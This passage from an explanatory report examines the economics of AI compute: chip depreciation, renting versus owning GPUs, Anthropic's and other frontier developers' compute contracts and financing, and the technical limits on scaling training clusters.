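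Lenders also take on some of the risk but try to limit it. Zeoli reports that loans secured on GPUs are repaid over three to five years, within the term of the customer's contract, so the lender depends more on whether the customer keeps paying than on the resale value of a six-year-old chip.

According to *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026), the lenders behind a $5 billion debt deal for xAI may take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 GPUs if the borrower defaults, and rent it out until they have their money back. McNulty doubts this would be easy, because a cluster's value depends on its condition and on the staff who know how to keep it running.

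### The dispute over depreciation

People also disagree publicly about how long chips stay valuable because the answer affects company accounts. A company spreads the cost of a chip over its assumed service life. For a $46,000 B200, the annual expense is $15,333 over three years or $7,667 over six. Assuming six years instead of three raises reported profit in the first three years and lowers it in the next three, but doesn't change the cash paid for the chip.

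The investor Michael Burry, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, says that the big technology companies assume their servers will last too long. He estimates that this will understate their depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and has called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Burry argues that Nvidia releases new products every 12 to 18 months, so each generation should lose its economic value sooner than the four to six years that Microsoft and Alphabet assume for some of their servers (Duprey, 2026, *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast*).

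Rents in 2026 are the main evidence against him. An H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 would have a book value after three years of $20,000 on a six-year straight-line schedule, which charges the same amount every year, and zero on a three-year one. Zeoli calculates that at a rent of $2.35 an hour and 70% utilization, the chip still earns about $12,000 a year after running costs. Three more years of that income, discounted at 8% a year, would be worth about $31,000 today, so the chip is worth more than its book value on either schedule.

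The hardware also seems to last. Google retired its P100s after nine years, and Microsoft retired its V100s after eight. Zeoli traces the widely cited 9% annual GPU failure rate to interruptions in one of Meta's training runs, most of which didn't require a new card. Operators of a US research cluster replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. The H100 rate is very uncertain because it is based on only about two replacements, but the true rate would have to be many times higher to support a three-year life.

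However, the chip's value depends on future rents, and current rents reflect a shortage. If the H100's net income halved in each of the next two years, its remaining income would be worth about $18,600, slightly less than its book value. Duprey expects that Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older chips. Rajgopal (2026) adds in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that the fact that old chips still work does not prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earned enough.

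Many of those who say older chips are still useful also profit from them. Nvidia's finance chief has said that the company's compute is fully used at every cloud it serves. An executive quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* says that his neocloud still runs GPUs whose book value has reached zero. Ornn, which runs a market for compute, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that demand for freely downloadable models keeps older GPUs useful. Their claims are consistent with current rents, so they are probably right about the present, but they have no special knowledge of rents in 2029.

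A narrower criticism is that companies shouldn't charge the same amount every year, even if the chips last six years. Zeoli estimates that the H100 bought in 2023 netted $32,500 in its first year and $14,700 in its third, while straight-line depreciation charged $6,667 in each. Profit therefore looks too high while a company's chips are new, and a fast-growing company has mostly new chips. DSHR (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Mind The GAAP Again*, comparing the chips to Bitcoin mining machines, which earned most of their money early. B200s bought in 2025 have not followed this pattern, because rents rose in their second year.

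For a laboratory choosing between renting and buying, a chip's service life affects the cost of owning it, but the accounting schedule does not change any cash payment. At the 2025 rent of $2.48, buying a B200 would have broken even at 85% utilization if the chip lasted six years, but not at any utilization if it lasted three.

### When renting is the better choice

Renting suits a short or uneven need. For the 90-day run priced earlier, buying the 10,000 B200s would have cost $460 million at IREN's price, while renting them on demand would have cost $150 million. The buyer would still own the chips afterwards, but would have to find another use for them or customers to rent them.

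When demand is uneven, the laboratory can apply the break-even to each block of chips separately. Suppose it needs 10,000 chips all year and another 20,000 for three months. The first 10,000 are always busy, so it should consider buying them. The other 20,000 would be busy only 25% of the year, below even the 33% break-even for chips bought at 2025 prices, so it should rent them if they are available.

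A provider can spread the cost of idle time over many customers, which a small owner cannot. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) prices four B200s at $16 an hour. At that rate, reserving them for one programmer for a month costs $10,752, while paying for the programmer's 160 working hours on a shared cluster costs $2,560.

Renting also lets a laboratory try a new type of chip for a few months before rewriting its software, without having to guess how long the chip will stay competitive. Some chips have also been hard to get any other way. When Cottier and colleagues wrote, Google rented out its TPUs but did not sell them.

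A laboratory without much capital may have to rent. The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about twenty times as much to buy as the value the training run used up, and few companies can raise such a sum before they have a product. Leasing only partly solves this problem. IREN financed the full $102 million price of an earlier order with a 36-month lease, but it still owes the payments if its customers leave.

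Finally, an owner needs a data centre with enough power to run the chips. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has complained of chips "sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and Blockworks' *Friday charts* reports that three new Amazon data centres in Oregon stood idle because the local utility would not connect them. In the example above, the owner of an idle B200 still pays about $32 a day for the purchase alone, or about $58 million for 10,000 chips that wait six months for power.

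## How frontier developers obtain their compute

Frontier developers get most of their compute through arrangements between renting chips by the hour and owning them. These differ in who pays for the building and the chips, and in how long the developer must keep paying.

In ordinary cloud rental, the provider already has the chips running, and the customer can leave when the rental term ends. Under a multi-year take-or-pay contract, the developer pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. That capacity often does not exist yet, and the provider borrows the money to build it against the developer's promise to pay. A supplier may also build a whole campus for one customer, as Amazon did for Anthropic with Project Rainier, a group of data centres that use Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer can also lease a building from one company and chips from another, and pay a contractor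 to run them. A developer with enough money, or with a rich enough parent company, can own both the buildings and the chips and run them itself.

### Renters and owners

OpenAI rents its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its capacity, measured by the electrical power it can draw, grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to about 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Its reported cloud spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. For Anthropic, Epoch AI bases its estimate on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, taken from a memo OpenAI wrote for its own investors. The figure may therefore be biased, though it fits what outsiders know about the size of Project Rainier.

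OpenAI has signed contracts worth about $730 billion, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026). OpenAI has no public filing of its own, and most of these contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730 billion it would still owe if its business stopped growing.

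Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI (SpaceX's AI subsidiary) and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that own data centres, and each receives a share of its parent's chips. That share is hard to estimate. Meta, for example, also uses AI chips to recommend advertisements, and Epoch AI says it cannot cleanly separate such uses from frontier research.

Labs owned by larger companies still compete for chips. Any chips that Google rents to Anthropic are unavailable to DeepMind. Meta also rents compute from other companies, and AIStockWire lists $65 billion of its signed contracts. SpaceX has become one of Anthropic's largest suppliers of compute.

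### Anthropic's minimum payments

Anthropic's contracts are the best documented, because the company filed a prospectus for its stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and had amended it three times by 17 November. But Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic redacted its chip prices from the published contracts, so readers cannot work out what it pays per chip-hour.

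The table combines the terms from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner (2026), *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

| Supplier | Period | Amount | When Anthropic may leave early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | April 2026 to July 2033 | At least $121.3 billion | If Google commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
| Amazon | May 2026 to April 2036 | At least $110.0 billion | If Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to remedy it |
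| Microsoft | November 2026 to mid-2033 | At least $44.9 billion | After a serious breach, or for any capacity Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | May 2026 into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | 2028 to 2031 | Estimated $125–150 billion | Payments depend on delivery and deployment |

The first three are take-or-pay contracts. If Anthropic had used only $100 billion of Google's capacity by July 2033, it would still owe roughly the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimum commitments come to about $34 billion a year.

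Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Epoch AI estimates that second-generation Trainium chips drew about half of the power used by Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic has written software that assigns each job to a suitable chip at one of its suppliers. This took "years of significant investment", according to the prospectus as quoted by Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The software gives Anthropic more suppliers to choose from than a company whose programs run only on Nvidia chips would have, but it cannot move work to a supplier with no free capacity.

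### The SpaceX contracts

Fortune (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had outgrown its infrastructure and so was renting compute from Elon Musk's SpaceX, even though Musk's AI models compete with Anthropic's. InterCapital valued the first agreement at up to $45 billion. Further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5 billion by October.

Once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. That is nearly as much as the average of $3.3 billion a month it spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Over a year, the bill will be $37 billion, more than the combined average yearly minimum for Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

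This large source of supply is also the easiest to lose. The fixed periods end in January and March 2027, and after that either company can end its agreement on 90 days' notice. This right protects Anthropic by capping the cost of a fall in demand at about three months' rent, or $9 billion. But SpaceX has the same right, and could take the chips back for its own models or rent them to someone else at a higher price.

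PitchBook (2026) estimated mid-year that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The contracts have grown a lot since, so the cost would probably be higher now. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic could find other suppliers, which would be difficult in this year's tight market.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in data centres that partners build and run for it, under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic expects this to cost less over the long term than buying the same capacity from a cloud provider, and to make it less dependent on its competitors.

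The plan also lets Anthropic commit to a building before it commits to the chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) quotes the aim as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". A site with power takes longer to obtain than chips, and a building leased now can house whichever chips are best when it is finished.

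Anthropic still owns little of the compute it uses. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, compared with $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure. By the end of June it had also signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun. Forlini puts the rent for Anthropic Direct at $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

Most of the money comes from outside lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how this works for more than a gigawatt of TPUs:

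1. Investors commit $34.5 billion in loans to a company set up only for this deal.
2. That company buys the TPUs in about 16 stages and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's rent repays the loans.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which helps Google make the TPUs, can take over the lease or have the chips sold. It then covers most lenders' remaining losses, up to about $29 billion.

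Broadcom's promise lowers the interest rate on the borrowing. The largest group of lenders it protects charges 5.75%, while unprotected lenders charge 8.5%. The protected lenders are also repaid first, which explains some of the difference, so the promise itself accounts for less than the full 2.75 percentage points.

The buildings have a similar arrangement. Developers at five sites borrowed $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, which the neocloud Fluidstack will rent and supply to Anthropic. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google will cover part of the loss. Epoch AI concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to hold back compute in the near term. Lenders agreed to much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, which supports this conclusion. But nearly all of the lending depended on a promise from Broadcom or Google, and the amount those companies can guarantee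 is limited.

In a separate deal, Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes (promises to pay later) instead of cash for chip rent. The notes normally carry 9% interest, added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of rent deferred for five years would grow to $1.56 billion.

Under these leases, Anthropic bears most of an owner's risks for five years. Some of the power and data-centre agreements run for 20 years and will outlast several generations of chips. Payments under these agreements rise every year, and there is no cap on the fuel costs passed on to Anthropic.

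### Why the reported totals range from $475 billion to $900 billion

Press reports differed widely on how much Anthropic had committed to spend on compute. The earliest total cited here is $517 billion, from The Information's September article *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. After the prospectus appeared in October, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the total at up to $750 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic left its own total blank until 2 November, when it gave $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the later figure of $900.9 billion.

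| Date in 2026 | Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | $517 billion | Compute deals of the previous 11 months | The Information |
| 26 October | $542–567 billion | $417 billion of commitments plus the estimate for TPUs from 2028 | Forlini |
| 26 October | At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases, including the SpaceX ceiling | Kahn |
| 26 October | Up to $750 billion | The same purchases plus chip leases | Kahn |
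| 2 November | $895.4 billion | Purchase commitments and leases, including recent ones | Rijo |
| 10 November | $900.9 billion | The same, updated | EconoTimes |
| 14 November | $671.5 billion | Signed contracts for computing power, at face value | AIStockWire |

Some of the increase is real. Between the end of 2025 and the end of June, minimum purchase commitments rose from $54.6 billion to $265.6 billion, and leases that had not yet begun rose from $50.2 billion to $321.4 billion. New and amended agreements added about $245 billion after June. The June figures and the later agreements sum to $832 billion, which is close to the official total, but Global Data Center Hub warns that the categories overlap, so this sum is only a rough guide.

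Forlini dates the $417 billion to 31 December 2025, which must be a mistake. On that day, Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started came to at most $105 billion.

The jump from $567 billion to $895 billion within a week in the autumn was mostly a change in what people counted. The larger total leaves out an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs from 2028, which the smaller one includes. According to Sean, Anthropic excludes that amount from its table of obligations. Adding it would bring the November total to more than $1 trillion.

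AIStockWire classes $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable and $218 billion as partly cancelable. This breakdown is probably a better guide to the company's exposure than the totals above, none of which is the amount it must pay unconditionally. However, the tally seems to leave out some building and power leases.

The payments are also spread over almost two decades. About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic proposed in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. That would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, less than the first year's payments, but the company already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

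### Compute costs and revenue in 2026

Anthropic spent 48 cents on compute and infrastructure for every dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third.

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Compute as a share of revenue | 48% | 58% |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

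The compute bill covers both research and serving customers. Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss primarily to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. It added that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts.

Judging by the company's wording, the short-term compute probably cost at least 13% more than multi-year capacity would have. If so, the extra cost was at least as large as the loss. The donation charge was also larger than the loss, so expensive compute was one of two causes, and either may have been enough on its own.

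Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Anthropic plans to replace the short-term compute with cheaper capacity as Anthropic Direct sites open. If it does, which largely depends on whether the sites open on time, the third quarter may be an exception.

In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, written for Epoch AI, Josh You reports that Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, or about fourfold a year, while OpenAI's has grown about threefold a year. Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power, and some of the growth in 2026 came from higher rents rather than more chips.

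### How much to book in advance

Anthropic usually buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that booking too much cuts into a developer's profits, while booking too little leaves it unable to serve its customers, who may then go elsewhere.

A simple model shows how the price of short-term compute affects the choice. Booking one more unit of capacity in advance lowers the expected cost if

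probability of needing the unit > long-term price ÷ short-term price

If short-term compute costs 25% more than long-term compute, a developer should book long-term compute only for what it is at least 80% likely to need. If short-term compute costs twice as much, the threshold falls to 50%.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects. If its forecasts are right, it will need more compute than it has booked nine times out of ten. In the model, this plan is cheapest only if short-term compute costs about 11% more than compute booked in advance. If the premium were larger, it would be cheaper to book more.

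The model leaves out bankruptcy, which was Amodei's reason for caution. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay according to use, and Kahn points out that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. In a shortage, Anthropic loses some profit and some customers, but $50 billion of unused capacity could bankrupt it. The model also assumes that a developer can always find short-term compute at some price. When it cannot, the case for booking early is stronger. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that it has underestimated its needs in the past and says that demand consistently exceeds what its compute can supply.

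### Suppliers who are also rivals and investors

Google, Amazon and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own shares in the company, buy its models and sell competing AI products. The prospectus warns that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are scarce. They can also learn about Anthropic's plans from the capacity it orders.

A supplier has reasons not to abuse this position. Amazon's $110 billion contract is about 19% of the cloud spending its customers have committed to, by Sean's calculation, and a supplier that owns shares in Anthropic loses money if the company does badly. Suppliers have less reason to avoid small harms. For example, Google might never cut Anthropic off but still give DeepMind the newest TPUs first.

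A developer that relies on its compute suppliers for investment also risks not receiving the money when it needs it most. In 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares and offered up to $20 billion more, on conditions that include revenue targets. If demand for Anthropic's models fell and it missed those targets, Google could defer the money while Anthropic still owed its minimum payments. Amazon bought $5 billion of shares and offered up to $15 billion more, which becomes available as it delivers capacity, so construction delays could delay that money too.

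Suppliers' support also makes it harder to judge independent demand for compute. When Google invests in Anthropic and Anthropic pays Google for TPUs, part of Google's cloud revenue may come from its own money. With quarterly revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic clearly has many paying customers, so supplier investment explains only some of its spending. Outsiders also lack a complete list of Anthropic's suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found that Akamai, a cloud company the prospectus never names, reports a commitment of about $11.6 billion from Anthropic.

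Governments can also interrupt access to rented compute. The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese developer can rent a cluster in another country and use it over the internet, so no chip enters China. A US rule of November 2026 addresses Chinese companies' remote access to large clusters. Because a regulator can order a foreign provider to close an account, renting carries a legal risk for these companies that using chips already in their own buildings does not.

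### How far this resembles the elastic cloud

"The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing," by Mell and Grance, describes a service in which customers obtain computing resources from a shared pool on their own, increase or decrease their use at will, and pay for what they use. Anthropic instead negotiates each large contract, often has whole sites to itself, and pays large minimums regardless of how much it uses.

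Anthropic can still expand quickly. Its compute bill rose 77% in a single quarter, and about half of the third-quarter total was for short-term commitments. Higher prices and capacity booked earlier account for some of that rise, but Anthropic evidently found a great deal of compute at short notice, for which it had to pay well above its long-term rates.

Reducing compute is much harder. Anthropic could let its short-term commitments lapse and, from early 2027, end its agreement with SpaceX within three months. But it would still owe an average of $34 billion a year to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, as well as the rent on its own chips and buildings. A slump in demand could therefore leave it with more compute for research than it would have chosen to buy.

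## How far rented compute can be scaled up

Like other early accounts of cloud computing, *Above the Clouds* (2009), a report by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, said that renting 1,000 servers for one hour would cost no more than renting one server for 1,000 hours, so a customer could finish sooner at no extra cost. In AI research, this holds for many small experiments but not for one large training run.

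### Independent experiments and a single training run

Suppose a researcher wants to compare 1,000 variants of a training method, and each test takes one GPU an hour. At $3 an hour, one GPU would take six weeks and cost $3,000. A thousand GPUs would finish in an hour for the same price. The tests don't exchange data, so the GPUs can be in different cities, and if one breaks, the researcher repeats only one $3 test. This works unless the researcher needs one test's result to choose the next, or the provider doesn't have 1,000 GPUs free.

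A large training run proceeds in steps, each of which starts from the result of the last. In each step, groups of GPUs process different parts of the training text and calculate how to adjust the model's parameters. They then combine their adjustments so that every group begins the next step with the same model. A step takes about 20 seconds at Meta, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Every GPU has to wait for the slowest one. Each round of communication also lasts as long as its slowest transfer, according to *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026), which describes the networks OpenAI and Microsoft use.

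Simple division gives less than ten hours for a million H100s to do the 10^25 FLOP run from the first section, but nobody could train a model that way, for the reasons below.

### Enough chips on one fast network

GPUs that exchange results every few seconds need to share a fast network, so 100,000 available GPUs spread over fifty data centres do not make a 100,000-GPU cluster. Far fewer GPUs are therefore available in large clusters than in total.

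Even inside one building, some connections are slower than others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the cluster on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 24,000 GPUs in eight blocks of 3,072. All the GPUs within a block could communicate at full speed at once, but the links between blocks had only a seventh of the capacity needed to do the same across blocks. Meta therefore divided the work so that most traffic stayed within a block.

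Engineers have since raised the limit. Araujo and colleagues calculate that a conventional network with three layers of switches can connect about 65,000 GPUs at full speed. OpenAI and Microsoft instead split each GPU's connection into eight slower ones, each on its own parallel network. With the same switches, this design connects 131,072 GPUs in only two layers and needs two-thirds as many optical parts. The companies have trained recent frontier models on such networks, including in one job that used 75,000 GPUs. But a provider has to design a building around such a network, and cannot assemble one on demand from spare machines.

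### Time lost to hardware faults

Because the GPUs work in step, a fault in one can stop them all. In 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every 3.1 hours. It attributed about 78% to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Most recoveries were automatic, and the run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

If the fault rate per chip stays the same, a cluster with ten times as many chips fails ten times as often. Llama 3's training had one interruption per GPU every 5.8 years, on average. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU run would stop about every 30 minutes.

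After a fault, the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and repeats the work done since then. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save may pause training. As an approximation,

share of time lost = saving time ÷ checkpoint interval + (restart time + half the checkpoint interval) ÷ time between faults

The next table assumes that saving takes 15 seconds, that a restart takes five minutes, and that both clusters have Llama 3's fault rate per GPU.

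| Checkpoint interval | Time lost with 16,384 GPUs | Time lost with 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 9% | 51% |
| 10 minutes | 8% | 35% |
| 4 minutes | 10% | 29% |

The larger cluster should save more often, but even at the best interval it loses 29% of its time, compared with 8% for the smaller one. A laboratory that rents 6.1 times as many GPUs would therefore get only about 4.7 times as much useful work.

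Restarts also take longer in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues found that connecting the GPUs took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000, and that a whole restart took up to ten minutes. They expected a fault every 18 minutes at that scale, so ten-minute restarts would leave 8 minutes in every 18 for training, or 44%. Counting the repeated work would lower that share further.

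However, the 18-minute figure may be too pessimistic. The same paper reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day and spent 95% to 97% of its time on useful training. At that rate, with eight GPUs per server, a job on 98,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 51 minutes. If each restart took ten minutes, about 80% of the time would be left for training.

To limit the damage from failures, Meta divided the 98,000 GPUs into 12 groups, each with a full copy of the model. When one group fails, the other 11 resume training after a stall of about three minutes. At one fault every 18 minutes, this raises the effective training time from 44% to 80%. Meta could run only one short test at full scale. It tested the effect on model quality with 256 GPUs and found no lasting harm.

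In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) simulated still larger clusters at Google, assuming that each chip fails once a year. With 2.4 million chips in one tightly coupled run, only 40% of the cluster's time went to useful work, even though the run could continue on fewer chips after a fault. Splitting the chips into eight loosely connected groups raised this to 80%. The assumed failure rate is far higher than Llama 3's but close to that of an older 1,024-GPU job at Meta, which failed every 7.9 hours according to *TrainMover* (2024).

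Newer chips are not necessarily more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a production study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s, possibly because they have more memory. Many faults do no lasting damage, though. At ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures.

### Why larger clusters can run more slowly

A cluster can also lose speed when nothing has failed. Llama 3's training ran at 43% of the chips' peak speed on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384. Meta kept each training step at 16 million tokens, so doubling the number of GPUs halved the work each one did between exchanges of data.

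With a million GPUs, each would have just 16 tokens per step. A developer can use more text per step, but beyond some point the extra text hardly improves each adjustment to the model. A developer can also use fewer chips for longer, but there is a practical limit to how long a training run can last. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains that developers have therefore scaled up mainly by adding GPUs, which increases the amount of data that must move every second.

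Speed can fall in much smaller clusters too. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on B200s whose throughput dropped by 22% when it grew from 16 servers to 60. The drop lasted until engineers changed how they divided the work.

But larger clusters don't always get less work from each GPU. In Meta's 98,000-GPU test, each H100 did about 450 trillion operations a second, more than in the Llama 3 run. The model had several trillion parameters, which gives each GPU more arithmetic to do between data exchanges. Very large clusters therefore suit very large models best, and would be a poor way to train a small model quickly.

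### Training across several sites

If no single building has enough chips, a developer can spread a run over several buildings, but signals take longer to travel between them. In Meta's network, the delay between GPUs in different buildings is 30 times that between GPUs in the same rack. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta copes with this delay. GPUs that share the work on a single layer of the model stay close together. GPUs in different buildings exchange adjustments and updated parameters, most of which can travel while other calculations continue. About 11% of the traffic travels between buildings.

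Li and colleagues say that Meta has run such jobs on about 100,000 GPUs since it trained Llama 4. These may not have been complete training runs, since Epoch AI reports that the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025 used 32,000 GPUs. *Multicluster training* lists other models trained across sites, including Google's Gemini, which used several data centres, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

Exchanging results at every training step becomes harder when sites are hundreds of kilometres apart. In Google's method, each site trains its own copy of the model, and the sites synchronize one piece at a time, each only every 24 steps. This needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and models of up to 9 billion parameters did as well on benchmarks as models trained in the usual way.

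It could also make interruptible rental useful for training, because groups of chips can join and leave during a run. In one test, Google started with four groups and at times increased to 16. This cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for ordinary training with the same extra chips.

A smaller experiment had a worse result. In *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026), a small model trained across three supercomputers reached a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 at a single site. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The sites may have synchronized too rarely, since the paper reports a setting of once every 1,000 steps. Google also found that its method compares better with ordinary training as models grow. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a frontier model, which is far larger than 9 billion parameters.

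The distance between data centres probably won't by itself stop frontier developers from scaling up training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concludes that a 10-gigawatt training run across 23 sites, connected by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, is technically feasible. Volunteers' computers are a less promising source of compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* finds that training over the ordinary internet is growing about 20-fold a year but is unlikely to reach frontier amounts of compute this decade.

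### Chips, memory, power and buildings

Better networks help a developer use more chips, but the supply of chips is also limited. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures most advanced AI chips. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that neither the company's most advanced production lines nor its packaging lines, which join each processor to its memory, could meet demand. TSMC's chief executive had already called the packaging capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*).

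According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), TSMC plans to expand its packaging capacity from about 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 260,000 by 2028, or roughly 41% a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing 2.5-fold a year. To keep up that pace, each packaged wafer would have to provide about 1.8 times as much computing power every year, unless other companies take over some of the packaging. Growth in sales may therefore slow.

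TSMC cannot expand its advanced chip packaging much faster at short notice. New packaging plants take three years to reach full output, and the machines take six to eight months to arrive, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Drágulhat a TSMC fejlett chipcsomagolása* (2026). Adding more memory to each chip also slows the packaging lines. Memory is scarce as well, and in October the same site reported that Dell expected a severe shortage until 2027.

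Finished chips then need a building with power. OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Li and colleagues say that limits on the electricity grid are pushing Meta to spread its training over several regions. Single sites can still be very large. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028.

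Training also puts an unusual strain on the grid, because tens of thousands of GPUs can start or stop at once. During the Llama 3 run, this made power use jump by tens of megawatts. OpenAI starts large jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the grid.

Installation adds delay. CoreWeave needed about three months to bring delivered hardware into service in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of that year. Overheating caused months of delay for many early systems that used Nvidia's GB200.

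### How long frontier developers can outgrow total supply

A developer can increase its compute faster than world supply grows as long as it can take over chips from other users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world total at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The five therefore had 38% to 51% of working compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%.

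If both the developers' use and world supply grow at steady rates, the time until the developers need all of it is

years = ln(1 ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(developers' yearly growth factor ÷ world's yearly growth factor)

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of that stock, and their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they would need all of it after 5.6 years, in mid-2031. The table also shows what happens if the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and if the developers' growth slows as well.

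| Starting share, end of 2025 | Developers 4×, world 3× | Developers 4×, world 2.5× | Developers 3×, world 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 20% | 5.6 years | 3.4 years | 8.8 years |
| All five, 38% | 3.3 years | 2.0 years | 5.3 years |
| All five, 51% | 2.3 years | 1.4 years | 3.7 years |

The rows for all five assume that each grows at the same rate, although Epoch AI knows too little about Google DeepMind and Meta to measure their growth. All the results are upper limits, because frontier developers will not get every chip. Google and Meta, for instance, earn a great deal from chips they use to select advertisements. If the two leaders could get only 80% of world supply, the 5.6 years would fall to 4.8.

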